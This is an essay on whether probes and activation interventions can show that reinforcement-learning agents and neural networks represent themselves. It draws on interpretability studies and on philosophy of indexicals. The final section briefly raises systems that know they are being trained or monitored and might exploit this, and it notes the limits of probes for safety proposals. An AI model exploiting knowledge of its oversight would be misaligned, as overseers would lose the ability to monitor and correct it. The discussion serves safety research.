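A 2026 blog post, *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?*, tries to apply the Sokoban method to two agents that share a small grid. Each must reach a goal at the end of one of three corridors and avoid colliding with the other. Agent A can't see B's goal and has to infer it from B's movements. A linear probe on A's hidden state predicted B's corridor with an F1 of 0.344 at the start, about what guessing would give, and 0.903 by the fifth step.

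The author then added the probe's direction for a different corridor to A's hidden state. A's action probabilities shifted slightly, but its route did not change in the expected way. Only the edit for the right-hand corridor affected the probabilities more than a random vector did, and its effect was 1.35 times as large. The author suggests that the network spreads this information over many dimensions and chooses actions using different directions from the one the probe found.

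The task allows other explanations. A already knows its own goal, so a new belief about B's corridor may require little or no change of route. A can also still see B moving, and could quickly correct the edit if the experimenter did not repeat it. The author also notes that both agents use the same weights, so the apparent inference about a partner could depend on the two networks being identical. A follow-up in the cooking game Overcooked was even harder to interpret. An edit for "dish" lowered the team's score by 20 points, but the author could not tell what had changed in the agent's processing.

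The author's geometric explanation is plausible, and a network with two activations shows how it can happen. Let a fact $s$ be either 1 or −1, let $n$ be unrelated noise, and let the activations be

$h = (s + n,\; n)$.

A probe that subtracts the second activation, $n$, from the first, $s + n$, recovers $s$ perfectly, so its direction is $(1, -1)$. If the network chooses its action from the sum of the activations, $s + 2n$, a push along $(1, -1)$ has no effect on the action because it raises one activation and lowers the other by the same amount. The push can therefore change the probe's output from −1 to 1 without changing the agent's action, even though the action depends on $s$.

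The probe predicts $s$ well because it uses the second activation to cancel noise, but this also makes its weights a poor guide to how the hidden state changes when $s$ changes. Subtracting the average state for $s = -1$ from the average for $s = 1$ gives $(2, 0)$, and adding this vector changes both the probe's reading and the network's sum by the right amount. The difference between averages is therefore often a better direction for editing the hidden state, but it can include anything else that tends to change with the decoded fact. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tried seven directions in a language model, including a probe's weights and the difference between averages. None reliably improved the model's answers, though the tests were small.

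Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, found a similar gap for the height of a robot's hand. Their model controls a simulated robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. A linear probe decoded the hand's height with an R² of 0.944. They pushed the model's representation along the probe's direction, just before the small network that turns it into movements. Moving through the full range of pushes towards a higher decoded position lowered the hand by 4.2 millimetres, while pushes of equal size in random directions raised it by 0.6 millimetres.

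They also calculated which change to the representation would make the model raise its hand. Changing the representation in that direction raised the hand by 9.8 millimetres, about as much as the best direction they found by testing small changes in the simulator. This confirms that the representation controls the arm, but it doesn't show that the model uses the hand's current height to decide how to move.

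The downward movement may be evidence that the model uses the decoded height as an estimate of where its hand is, although Jeong and colleagues treat it as a failure to steer. A controller that overestimates the height of its hand should lower it, just as a driver whose speedometer reads too high will slow down. This explanation doesn't fit all of Jeong and colleagues' results. Pushes along the probes' directions also had the opposite effect for three other quantities, but for the remaining three they had almost no effect or moved the quantity in the direction of the push.

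*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) notes that different interventions can produce the same behaviour, so successful steering doesn't show that the edit recreated an activation the model naturally uses. For example, adding a vector for "I carry the flag" might send an agent home simply by making it turn around.

### Training an agent to act on its own reports

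Researchers can train an agent to use the decoded information, rather than test whether it already does. *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk* (Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz, 2022) does this with an agent in a 3D building that has a central room and four outer rooms. Each outer room contains a duck with an invented name tag, such as "dax" or "kleeg". The agent has to find the duck named in an instruction, then starts again from the centre with a new instruction. The tags usually stay in place but are occasionally shuffled, so the agent has to remember which duck is where.

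The researchers trained a decoder to report which room each tag was in, based on the agent's memory. An ordinary decoder's report isn't passed to the agent, so it can't affect the agent. When the researchers fed the report back to the agent as an extra input, it made almost no difference. The agent's memory already contained the same information, so training didn't encourage it to use the report.

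Causal self-talk solves this by sometimes removing the memory during training. If $f$ is the network's memory update, $x_{t+1}$ the next observation and $z_t$ the report, the update after a reset is

$m'_{t+1} = f([x_{t+1}, z_t],\, m_0)$,

where $m_0$ is the agent's memory from the start of the episode. The report is now the agent's only source of what it has since learned about the ducks. In one version of the method, the agent continues from the reset memory and learns from the reward it earns. In another, training penalizes differences between its action probabilities with and without the reset, and in a third it penalizes differences between the resulting memories.

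Roy and colleagues replaced the agent's report with one that placed the required duck in a randomly chosen room, then recorded where the agent went. With ordinary decoders, the agent went to that room no more often than chance, and with the fed-back report only slightly more often. All three versions of causal self-talk made it go there substantially more often. When the reports were English sentences, training on reward worked best and the version that compared memories gave little benefit. True reports also helped the agent earn rewards when the tags moved after every trial.

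This shows that a report can affect what an agent does, but not that an ordinary agent uses the facts a probe finds in it. The tests also required resetting the agent's memory, so they don't show whether it would act on a false report that contradicted what it remembered. The reports were about ducks, but the same training could use reports about the agent's own position or what it is carrying.

### Use without readability

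Conversely, an agent can use information that a probe can't find. This can happen when the information is encoded in a form the probe can't decode, such as the grid-like code in the corridor example, which a linear probe can't decode. Swapping whole hidden states can detect such information because it doesn't require a probe.

*From Prediction to Self* (Ye, 2026) describes a toy recurrent network of 192 units that predicts four artificial wave signals. It has no body, map or game to play. The network's actions add to one of the signals, so it can predict that signal better if it takes those actions into account.

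In one experiment, Ye cut the link between the network's actions and the signal. The network recovered to 74.8% of its normal accuracy, compared with 57.2% for a control network whose "actions" were random noise with similar statistics. Ye takes this as evidence that the first network had implicitly learned which changes it was causing. In another experiment, Ye used a linear probe to detect moments when the network had acted within the last 50 steps but was no longer acting. The linear probe found only 12.3% of these moments and a nonlinear probe found 1.4%, even though an auxiliary loss trained the network to represent them.

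Ye then gave the network a fifth input, a fading record of the size of its recent actions:

$\tau_t = 0.95\,\tau_{t-1} + 0.05\,\lvert a_t \rvert$.

Ye compares this to proprioception. The probe's recall rose to 56.5%, which isn't very surprising because the new input directly shows much of the answer. After 20 steps without action, the record still has about 36% of its value.

Ye calls the difference between using an action and representing it readably an "encoding gap". The distinction is sound, but the experiments don't quite test use and representation of the same fact. The network needs information about what it is doing now or did a moment ago to correct its predictions. The fact that it acted 40 steps earlier is of little use for this, so the probe may have failed because the network didn't need to retain that information.

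A further experiment, in which actions affected the signal after two steps, examined whether the network represented that it was currently acting. An auxiliary loss trained both the network and a control to represent this, and probes decoded it with 95.3% and 91.9% accuracy, respectively. Ye then removed the loss and ran both for another 5,000 steps. Accuracy was still 94.9% in the network, whose actions came from its own state, but fell to 53.9% in the control, close to chance. Ye concludes that such a representation lasts only if it is useful for prediction.

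The experiment gives this attractive idea limited support. Ye froze all the weights for the final 5,000 steps, so the control can't have gradually unlearned an encoding it no longer needed. Something in its running state or inputs must have changed. Most of Ye's results also come from a single random seed. "Recently acted" was also less stable, with accuracy falling from 80% to 70% after Ye removed its loss.

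### A protocol for "I am here" and "I carry the flag"

These experiments suggest a fairly short procedure for testing a self-related variable.

1. Find moments when two values of the variable call for different actions and the current observation is compatible with both. Write down the expected action before making any edits.
2. Record hidden states at matched moments for each value and subtract one average from the other. Use separate episodes to choose a size for the edit that changes the probe's reading without pushing the activations outside their normal range.
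3. On new episodes, compare the edit with no edit, with many random directions of equal size, and with the direction for an unrelated variable. Count only the expected action as a success, not any change in behaviour.
4. Make the edit in reverse, then swap in hidden states from matched episodes. If the edits fail but the swaps work, the agent probably uses the information in a form that the chosen direction misses.

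The table applies this to a maze with two identical-looking junctions and to a version of Capture the Flag with no flag display.

| Edit | Situation | Expected behaviour if the agent uses the variable |
|---|---|---|
| "I am here": from the west junction to the east one | The goal is to the left from the west junction and to the right from the east one | It turns right, then corrects its course when it sees a familiar landmark |
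| "I carry the flag": from no to yes | The agent is in a plain corridor on its way to the opponents' base | It turns back and runs into its own flag, as if to score |
| "I carry the flag": from yes to no | The agent is carrying the flag home | It turns back towards the opponents' base to look for a flag |

The agent's exact destination helps to exclude other explanations. An agent that runs home might be going to defend its base, but running straight into its own flag makes sense only for a player trying to score. A useful control is to make the corresponding edit for "my teammate carries the flag". If that also sends the agent to its own flag, the direction for "I carry the flag" may represent only that someone on its team has the flag.

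## Whether decoded state amounts to a model of oneself

Suppose the edit from "I don't carry the flag" to "I carry the flag" works, and the agent runs into its own flag as if to score. This shows that the information is present and that the agent uses it. But the experimenter supplied the word "I", and the network may contain only something like "flag in hand, so head home", with nothing that represents who is holding the flag. Before asking whether the agent represents this as a fact about itself, we need to know what it takes to represent anything.

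### How a position code can be wrong

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three conditions for saying that a network's activations represent a property of its input. The activations must carry information about the property, the network must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property. In one of her examples, a language model wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. A researcher might suggest that the model mistook "waltzes" for a verb. That explanation makes sense only if the model can misrepresent a word's part of speech.

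Information alone cannot explain how a state could misrepresent something, as Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) show with an example in *Use and usability*. Someone who puts on prism glasses that flip the visual image will at first reach left for an object on the right. We would naturally say that their visual system misrepresents where things are. Yet their brain activity still depends on the object's location as reliably as before, so it carries just as much information.

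A position probe can hide an agent's mistakes in the same way, because researchers fit it to the true positions. For example, an agent might learn to walk 10 metres down a featureless corridor to an unmarked reward. If the experimenter then makes each step 10% longer without changing the reading of the agent's movement sensor, the agent will stop at 11 metres. A probe fitted to the new recordings will scale up its estimates by 10% and decode the true position perfectly. A probe fitted before the change and not refitted will give a false reading of 10 metres, which explains why the agent stopped where it did.

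Harding proposes to test for misrepresentation by correcting the activations. When the agent passes the true 10-metre mark in the corridor, the old probe will read about 9.1 metres. If editing the activations to raise this reading to 10 makes the agent stop, the position code was misrepresenting the agent's location, and that error is why the agent would otherwise have walked on.

In the dialogue *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, one speaker complains that most interpretability research does not deal with misrepresentation. The complaint fits much of the work on decoding position. For example, the decoder was often wrong about where the navigation agent was in the I-maze, and the researchers scored this as low decoding accuracy. If the agent had also acted as though it were at the other end of the maze, the agent itself would have been wrong about its position.

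*Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the condition about error, arguing that representation and misrepresentation don't explain anything by themselves, so a test for representation need not mention both. It also objects that Harding's conditions are relative to a task. By her standard, a foraging agent that used its position to find its way back to food but not to escape predators would represent its position only in the first task. This may be a fair objection to a definition, but the condition about error is useful in experiments on agents because it separates the agent's estimate from the probe's.

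If a position code met all three conditions, it would still be unclear whether the agent represents the position as its own. Harding says she uses "representation" in a thin sense that applies to components of a system. Even cruise control represents the car's speed in this sense, since it can also register the wrong speed, for example after someone fits larger tyres.

### The shopper with the torn sack

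In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), the philosopher John Perry describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realized that he was that shopper. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. The belief was true, it was about him, and it guided his behaviour, since it kept him pushing his cart around the aisles. But he stopped and fixed the sack only when he came to believe "I am making a mess".

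An indexical is a word such as "I", "here" or "now", whose reference depends on who uses it, where and when. Perry calls the "I" in his new belief, "I am making a mess", essential because replacing it with another term would leave his change in behaviour unexplained. The belief "John Perry is making a mess" would make him check his own cart only if he also believed that he was John Perry. In another version of the story, he sees himself in a mirror, mistakes the figure for someone else and thinks, correctly, "he is making a mess". Perry remarks that he would then speed up rather than check his own cart.

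An agent could make the same mistake. Suppose a Capture the Flag agent has a map with a dot for every player, and the map shows an opponent closing in on one of them. The agent sets off to rescue that player, which is its own avatar. A probe could decode the threatened player's position perfectly, and editing the decoded representation could confirm that it affects the agent's route. Both results would concern the agent's own position, but the agent would be treating it as another player's.

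Perry's solution is to distinguish the state a believer is in from what the believer thereby believes. All the shoppers who are ready to say "I am making a mess" are in the same kind of state, which leads each of them to look in their own cart. But they believe different things, because each belief is about a different person. Similarly, if two of the five copies of the network in OpenAI Five had the same activations for "an enemy is close", they would tend to make the same choice, although the facts concern two different heroes. The copies share a state with a certain effect on action, so interventions are better suited than probes to identifying it.

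In *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, Lewis (1979) imagines two gods who know every true proposition about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which god he is. A fuller description of the world can't supply this missing knowledge, because they already have a complete one.

Lewis concludes that to believe something is to ascribe a property to oneself. Let $P$ be an ordinary proposition, understood as the set of possible worlds in which it is true. Believing $P$ then means ascribing to oneself the property

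$\{\, i : w(i) \in P \,\}$,

which is the set of all possible individuals $i$ whose world $w(i)$ belongs to $P$. Everyone in a given world has such a property or nobody does. The property of living on the tallest mountain belongs to one god and not the other, so it corresponds to no proposition.

An agent playing the Atari game Boxing could have perfect coordinates for both boxers without knowing which one it controls. If it always controls the boxer of the same colour, it doesn't need this information, because training can fit its behaviour to that colour.

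In lecture notes on Lewis, Holton (2005) points out that the theory places the self in the attitude rather than in its content. This is awkward for probing, since probes are used to find content. A probe may find "two steps from a wall" in the activations, and there may be nothing else to find, because the rest consists in how the network acts on that content. Critics object that Lewis leaves self-ascription itself unexplained. Philosophers also still disagree about whether any indexicals are essential. Perry (2022), in *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, maintains that some are, at least in the sense he originally intended.

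### Who is two steps from the wall?

Perry later argued, in *Thought without Representation* (1986), that a thought can concern something it does not represent. When someone looks out of the window and says "It is raining", they mean that it is raining there, but no word in the sentence stands for the place, which the context supplies. Musholt, in *Nonconceptual Self-Consciousness?*, applies this idea to perception. A creature that sees how far away an object is has information that concerns itself, but it need not represent itself as the one at that distance.

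An agent with a first-person camera might have activations that encode "wall two steps ahead". This fact relates the avatar to the wall, but the network needs to represent only the distance, 2. Every distance it computes from its camera is a distance from the same avatar, so a symbol for the avatar would have the same value at every step and would never change a decision. Training for reward therefore creates no pressure for such a symbol to develop. Musholt makes a similar point about organisms, arguing that explicit self-representation would be an unnecessary burden if they could act successfully without it.

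The argument also applies to many allocentric codes. The ForageWorld network was trained to estimate two coordinates that always belonged to the same avatar, so it did not have to represent whose they were. A map that holds the agent and several landmarks in the same coordinate system is a better candidate for self-representation. The network has to treat the agent's entry differently from the others, because that entry moves when the agent acts and every route starts from it.

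Other philosophers count much simpler information as a form of self-representation. Bermúdez (2001) argues that the sophisticated, conceptual kinds of self-consciousness grow out of primitive kinds found in vision, bodily awareness and spatial reasoning. A creature can have the primitive kinds without any concept of itself. He took the same view in an earlier book, writing that "infants are born into the first-person perspective" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Phenomenological Approaches to Self-Consciousness*).

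An entry on self-consciousness in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains why this view is attractive. Defining self-consciousness as the ability to have thoughts that one would express with "I" is circular, because "I" is a device for referring to oneself self-consciously. One way to avoid this circularity is to start from information that a subject cannot fail to recognize as being about itself. The entry's examples include proprioception, cognitive maps and visual information about one's position relative to objects. It draws on the psychologist James Gibson, who observed that what we see always contains information about ourselves. For instance, as we move, the scene appears to flow outwards from the point we are heading towards.

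Simulated agents often receive information of this sort. A robot's joint sensors measure only its own joints, and a first-person image shows a wall only from the agent's viewpoint. If receiving such information were enough for a minimal self-representation, nearly every agent described so far would have one. But Bermúdez was writing about humans and other animals, and a network could receive the same information without being conscious of anything.

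According to Bermúdez, seeing that a wall is close can't go wrong in the way that Perry's glimpse in the mirror did, because the perceiver can't mistake someone else for themselves. Musholt's main objection is that this immunity to error exists because experience doesn't represent the self. If it did, it could presumably misrepresent which individual that self was. A commenter who had defended a view like Bermúdez's asked whether she thought such views could not possibly explain the immunity. Musholt answered that her book makes that stronger claim, but that she wasn't certain she had a convincing argument for it.

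Probes and interventions can't settle this dispute, because both sides can agree about what information a system has and how the system acts on it, yet disagree over whether to call it a representation of the self. A study should therefore state which standard it uses. Finding self-representation in an agent with joint sensors would be unsurprising under Bermúdez's standard, while Musholt's requires something more, which experiments can look for.

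### Telling oneself from a teammate

A network benefits from a symbol for itself when it has to track the same kind of fact about several individuals. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry makes the related point that people probably can't properly grasp a psychological concept unless they can apply it to both themselves and others. This suggests looking for self-models in games with teammates.

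The easiest experiment compares how well probes decode a fact about the agent, such as its health, with how well they decode the same fact about teammates and objects. Higher accuracy for the agent is weak evidence of a self-model, because the agent's own health may be on display while a teammate is often out of sight. Even with equal visibility, accuracy might be higher only because the agent's own health matters more for reward. A separate neuron for a teammate's flag, like the one in the Capture the Flag agent, is also weak evidence.

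A more informative test is whether the network encodes "I carry the flag" and "my teammate carries the flag" in the same way. A researcher could fit a probe for the first fact and apply it, without refitting, to moments when only the teammate carries a flag. If the probe responds just as strongly, the network probably encodes "our team has the flag". If it doesn't respond, the network may encode the two facts in unrelated ways, or it may use the same format for both players but store each player's facts in a different set of directions.

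A shared format should show up across many facts. Let $u_k$ be the direction in the hidden state that encodes fact $k$ about the agent, such as its health or its flag, and let $v_k$ be the direction for the same fact about the teammate. With a shared format, there should be a single matrix $M$ such that

$v_k \approx M u_k$

for every fact. The researcher has to fit $M$ on some facts and test it on others. In a hidden state with 512 dimensions, some matrix will map any ten independent directions onto any other ten, so a good fit to the original facts means nothing. If the test succeeds, the network has something like a general notion of a player, with the agent as one instance. An intervention could then exchange the activations for the two players' positions and check whether the agent chooses the route that would be right from its teammate's position.

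Ye tried to train the small signal-predicting network to distinguish another agent's actions from its own, but the network detected the other agent's recent actions less than 3% of the time. Ye attributes the failure to the difficulty of separating the two agents' effects, which arrived mixed together through a single channel. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether such a network could tell itself from others if it had clearer signals.

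Ye also tried to connect the network's state to the word "i". The network received phrases such as "i moved" shortly after it had acted and "the world changed" during quiet periods. A linear probe matched its state to the right kind of phrase with 80.1% accuracy, compared with 64.4% for a control network and 50% for guessing. Ye describes this as grounding the first-person pronoun. But the experimenter chose the word, and the same procedure should work equally well with "x moved". The result shows that recent action can be decoded from the network's state, but leaves open whether the network represents that action as its own.

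A more direct test would be to change which avatar the agent controls. Suppose a game has a red and a blue avatar that differ only in colour, and partway through an episode the agent's actions stop moving the red one and start moving the blue one. An agent that represents which avatar it controls should detect the change within a few steps. The output of a probe fitted beforehand to the controlled avatar's position should then jump from the red avatar's position to the blue one's. Decoded health and carried objects should also switch to the blue avatar's, although nobody has told the agent that these properties belong together.

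The agent's training affects what this test can show. If the agent controlled the red avatar in every training episode, training did not require it to learn anything more general than "red", and we should expect it to fail. If the assignment was random in each episode, the agent had to learn to find its avatar, but a switch halfway through an episode would still be new. The table adds two other situations that an agent should not have met in training.

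| Situation | If the agent only has information that concerns its avatar | If it also represents which individual it is |
|---|---|---|
| Control passes from the red avatar to the blue one | It continues to steer by the red avatar's position | It soon steers by the blue avatar's position and protects the blue avatar's health |
| A screen on the wall shows its avatar from behind, with a removable trap on its back | It ignores the trap, or looks for it near the screen | It removes the trap from its own back |
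| A message warns that player 3 is under attack, and the agent is player 3 | It goes to look for player 3 | It defends itself |

The second situation is modelled on the mirror test for animals. An experimenter puts a red mark on a sleeping chimpanzee's face. When the chimpanzee wakes and sees itself in a mirror, it touches the mark. According to the encyclopedia entry, the chimpanzee has matched the image to its own body, but this may not mean that it is aware of itself as a subject with its own perspective. The same caution applies to any agent that passes the test.

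### Control as the mark of one's own body

Either of Lewis's gods could find out which god he was by deciding to throw something and seeing whether manna fell. An agent that doesn't know which avatar it controls can find out the same way, by acting and watching which one moves.

In *Contingency-Aware Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Choi and colleagues (2019) built this idea into an exploration method for Atari games. They trained a network to infer the agent's action from successive frames, using an attention mechanism that weights different parts of the screen. The attention often settled on the player's character without anyone having labeled it, because the character usually provides evidence of the action and the scenery doesn't. The agent then used the attended location to keep count of the places it had visited and to seek out new ones.

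Lamb and colleagues (2022) used a similar principle to learn a latent state restricted to what the agent can control. Their model predicts an action from two observations that may be many steps apart,

$p(a_t \mid \phi(x_t), \phi(x_{t+k}), k)$,

where $\phi$ is the encoder, $x_t$ is the observation at time $t$ and $k$ is the number of steps between the observations. Training also limits how much information the encoder can pass on. It therefore tends to discard whatever doesn't help to identify the action, such as changes in the lighting or the movements of other agents.

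An avatar's response to the agent's actions is a good clue that it belongs to the agent, but responsiveness is a poor definition of the agent's body. A pushed block also responds, and a carried flag follows the avatar's every movement. An avatar waiting to respawn responds to nothing but still belongs to the agent. The agent also can't raise or lower health directly, so to treat health as its own, it must first find its avatar and then link properties such as health to that avatar.

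Ye offers a numerical measure of control. "Agency gain" compares two predictors of the next observation $o_{t+1}$, only one of which receives the network's action:

$\mathcal{A}_t = \lVert o_{t+1} - \hat{o}^{\,\text{world}}_{t+1} \rVert^2 - \lVert o_{t+1} - \hat{o}^{\,\text{self}}_{t+1} \rVert^2$.

The gain is positive when knowing the action improves the prediction. In the main experiments, knowing the action cut the prediction error by about 84%. But when Ye trained the network's actions to maximize the gain, they became nearly constant and the gain vanished. A predictor can learn the effect of a constant action without receiving the action as input, so the gain is near zero for a body that always does the same thing.

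Agency gain also isn't specific to the self. If the better-informed predictor is given a teammate's actions instead, it will predict the teammate's movements better. The formula refers to the "self" only because the designer supplied the agent's own actions. The measure was also almost the same with and without the input that records recent actions (80.7% and 81.1% in a single run), although that input had greatly affected what a probe could read. Agency gain measures how useful it is to know the agent's actions, not whether the network represents them as its own.

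The rubber-hand illusion can fool people about which body is theirs. An experimenter hides a person's hand and strokes it in time with a visible rubber one, and people report feeling the touch on the rubber hand. An experimenter could test an agent similarly by making another avatar copy its movements for a few seconds. If the agent then retreats when the copy is injured, it has mistaken another body for its own. By Musholt's reasoning, this mistake would be evidence of explicit self-representation, because an agent that didn't represent which body is its own could not be wrong about it. The experiment would need to control for how the agent usually responds to injured teammates.

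### What these tests leave untouched

An agent could pass all these tests by representing only its avatar in the game, without any information about being a trained program. The usual method can't test for some facts about the network itself, because a probe needs labels that vary. "I carry the flag" is true in some frames and false in others, but "I am a neural network" is true in every frame, so a probe that always outputs "yes" will always be right, whatever the activations contain. In the notation used earlier, the uncertainty $H(T)$ is zero, so the mutual information is zero too.

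Other facts of this kind vary, such as whether the current run is part of training or a test. A probe trained to detect this might succeed only because the tests use unfamiliar maps. Language models allow more varied experiments, because researchers can compare a model's activations for statements about itself with those for the same statements about another model. But Perry's problem arises here too. In his example, which Lewis borrows, an amnesiac named Rudolf Lingens is lost in a library and reads a biography of himself, but still doesn't know who he is. A language model could likewise represent facts about itself without representing that they are about itself, like the predictor in Mexico that Byrnes imagined.

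These limits matter for safety proposals that depend on a system having no self-model, such as the Scientist AI or the self-unaware oracle. A failed probe can't prove that a self-model is absent, because the system may encode it nonlinearly or only in situations the researchers didn't record. If Perry and Lewis are right, a stronger probe might not help, since a system can treat information as being about itself without containing any symbol for itself. Probes are more useful for refuting claims of absence. If designers claimed that a predictor had no information about which of several machines it was running on, a probe that identified the machine and clearly beat its baselines would show that they were wrong.

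Self-models become a safety concern when a system understands its own situation, for example that people are training or monitoring it, and has goals that could lead it to exploit this knowledge. A successful position probe is evidence of neither. A robot vacuum cleaner also keeps track of its position, and this isn't considered a sign of hidden goals. A safety test based on decoding position would flag nearly every competent navigator and miss a chatbot that had no avatar but represented its own training in detail.
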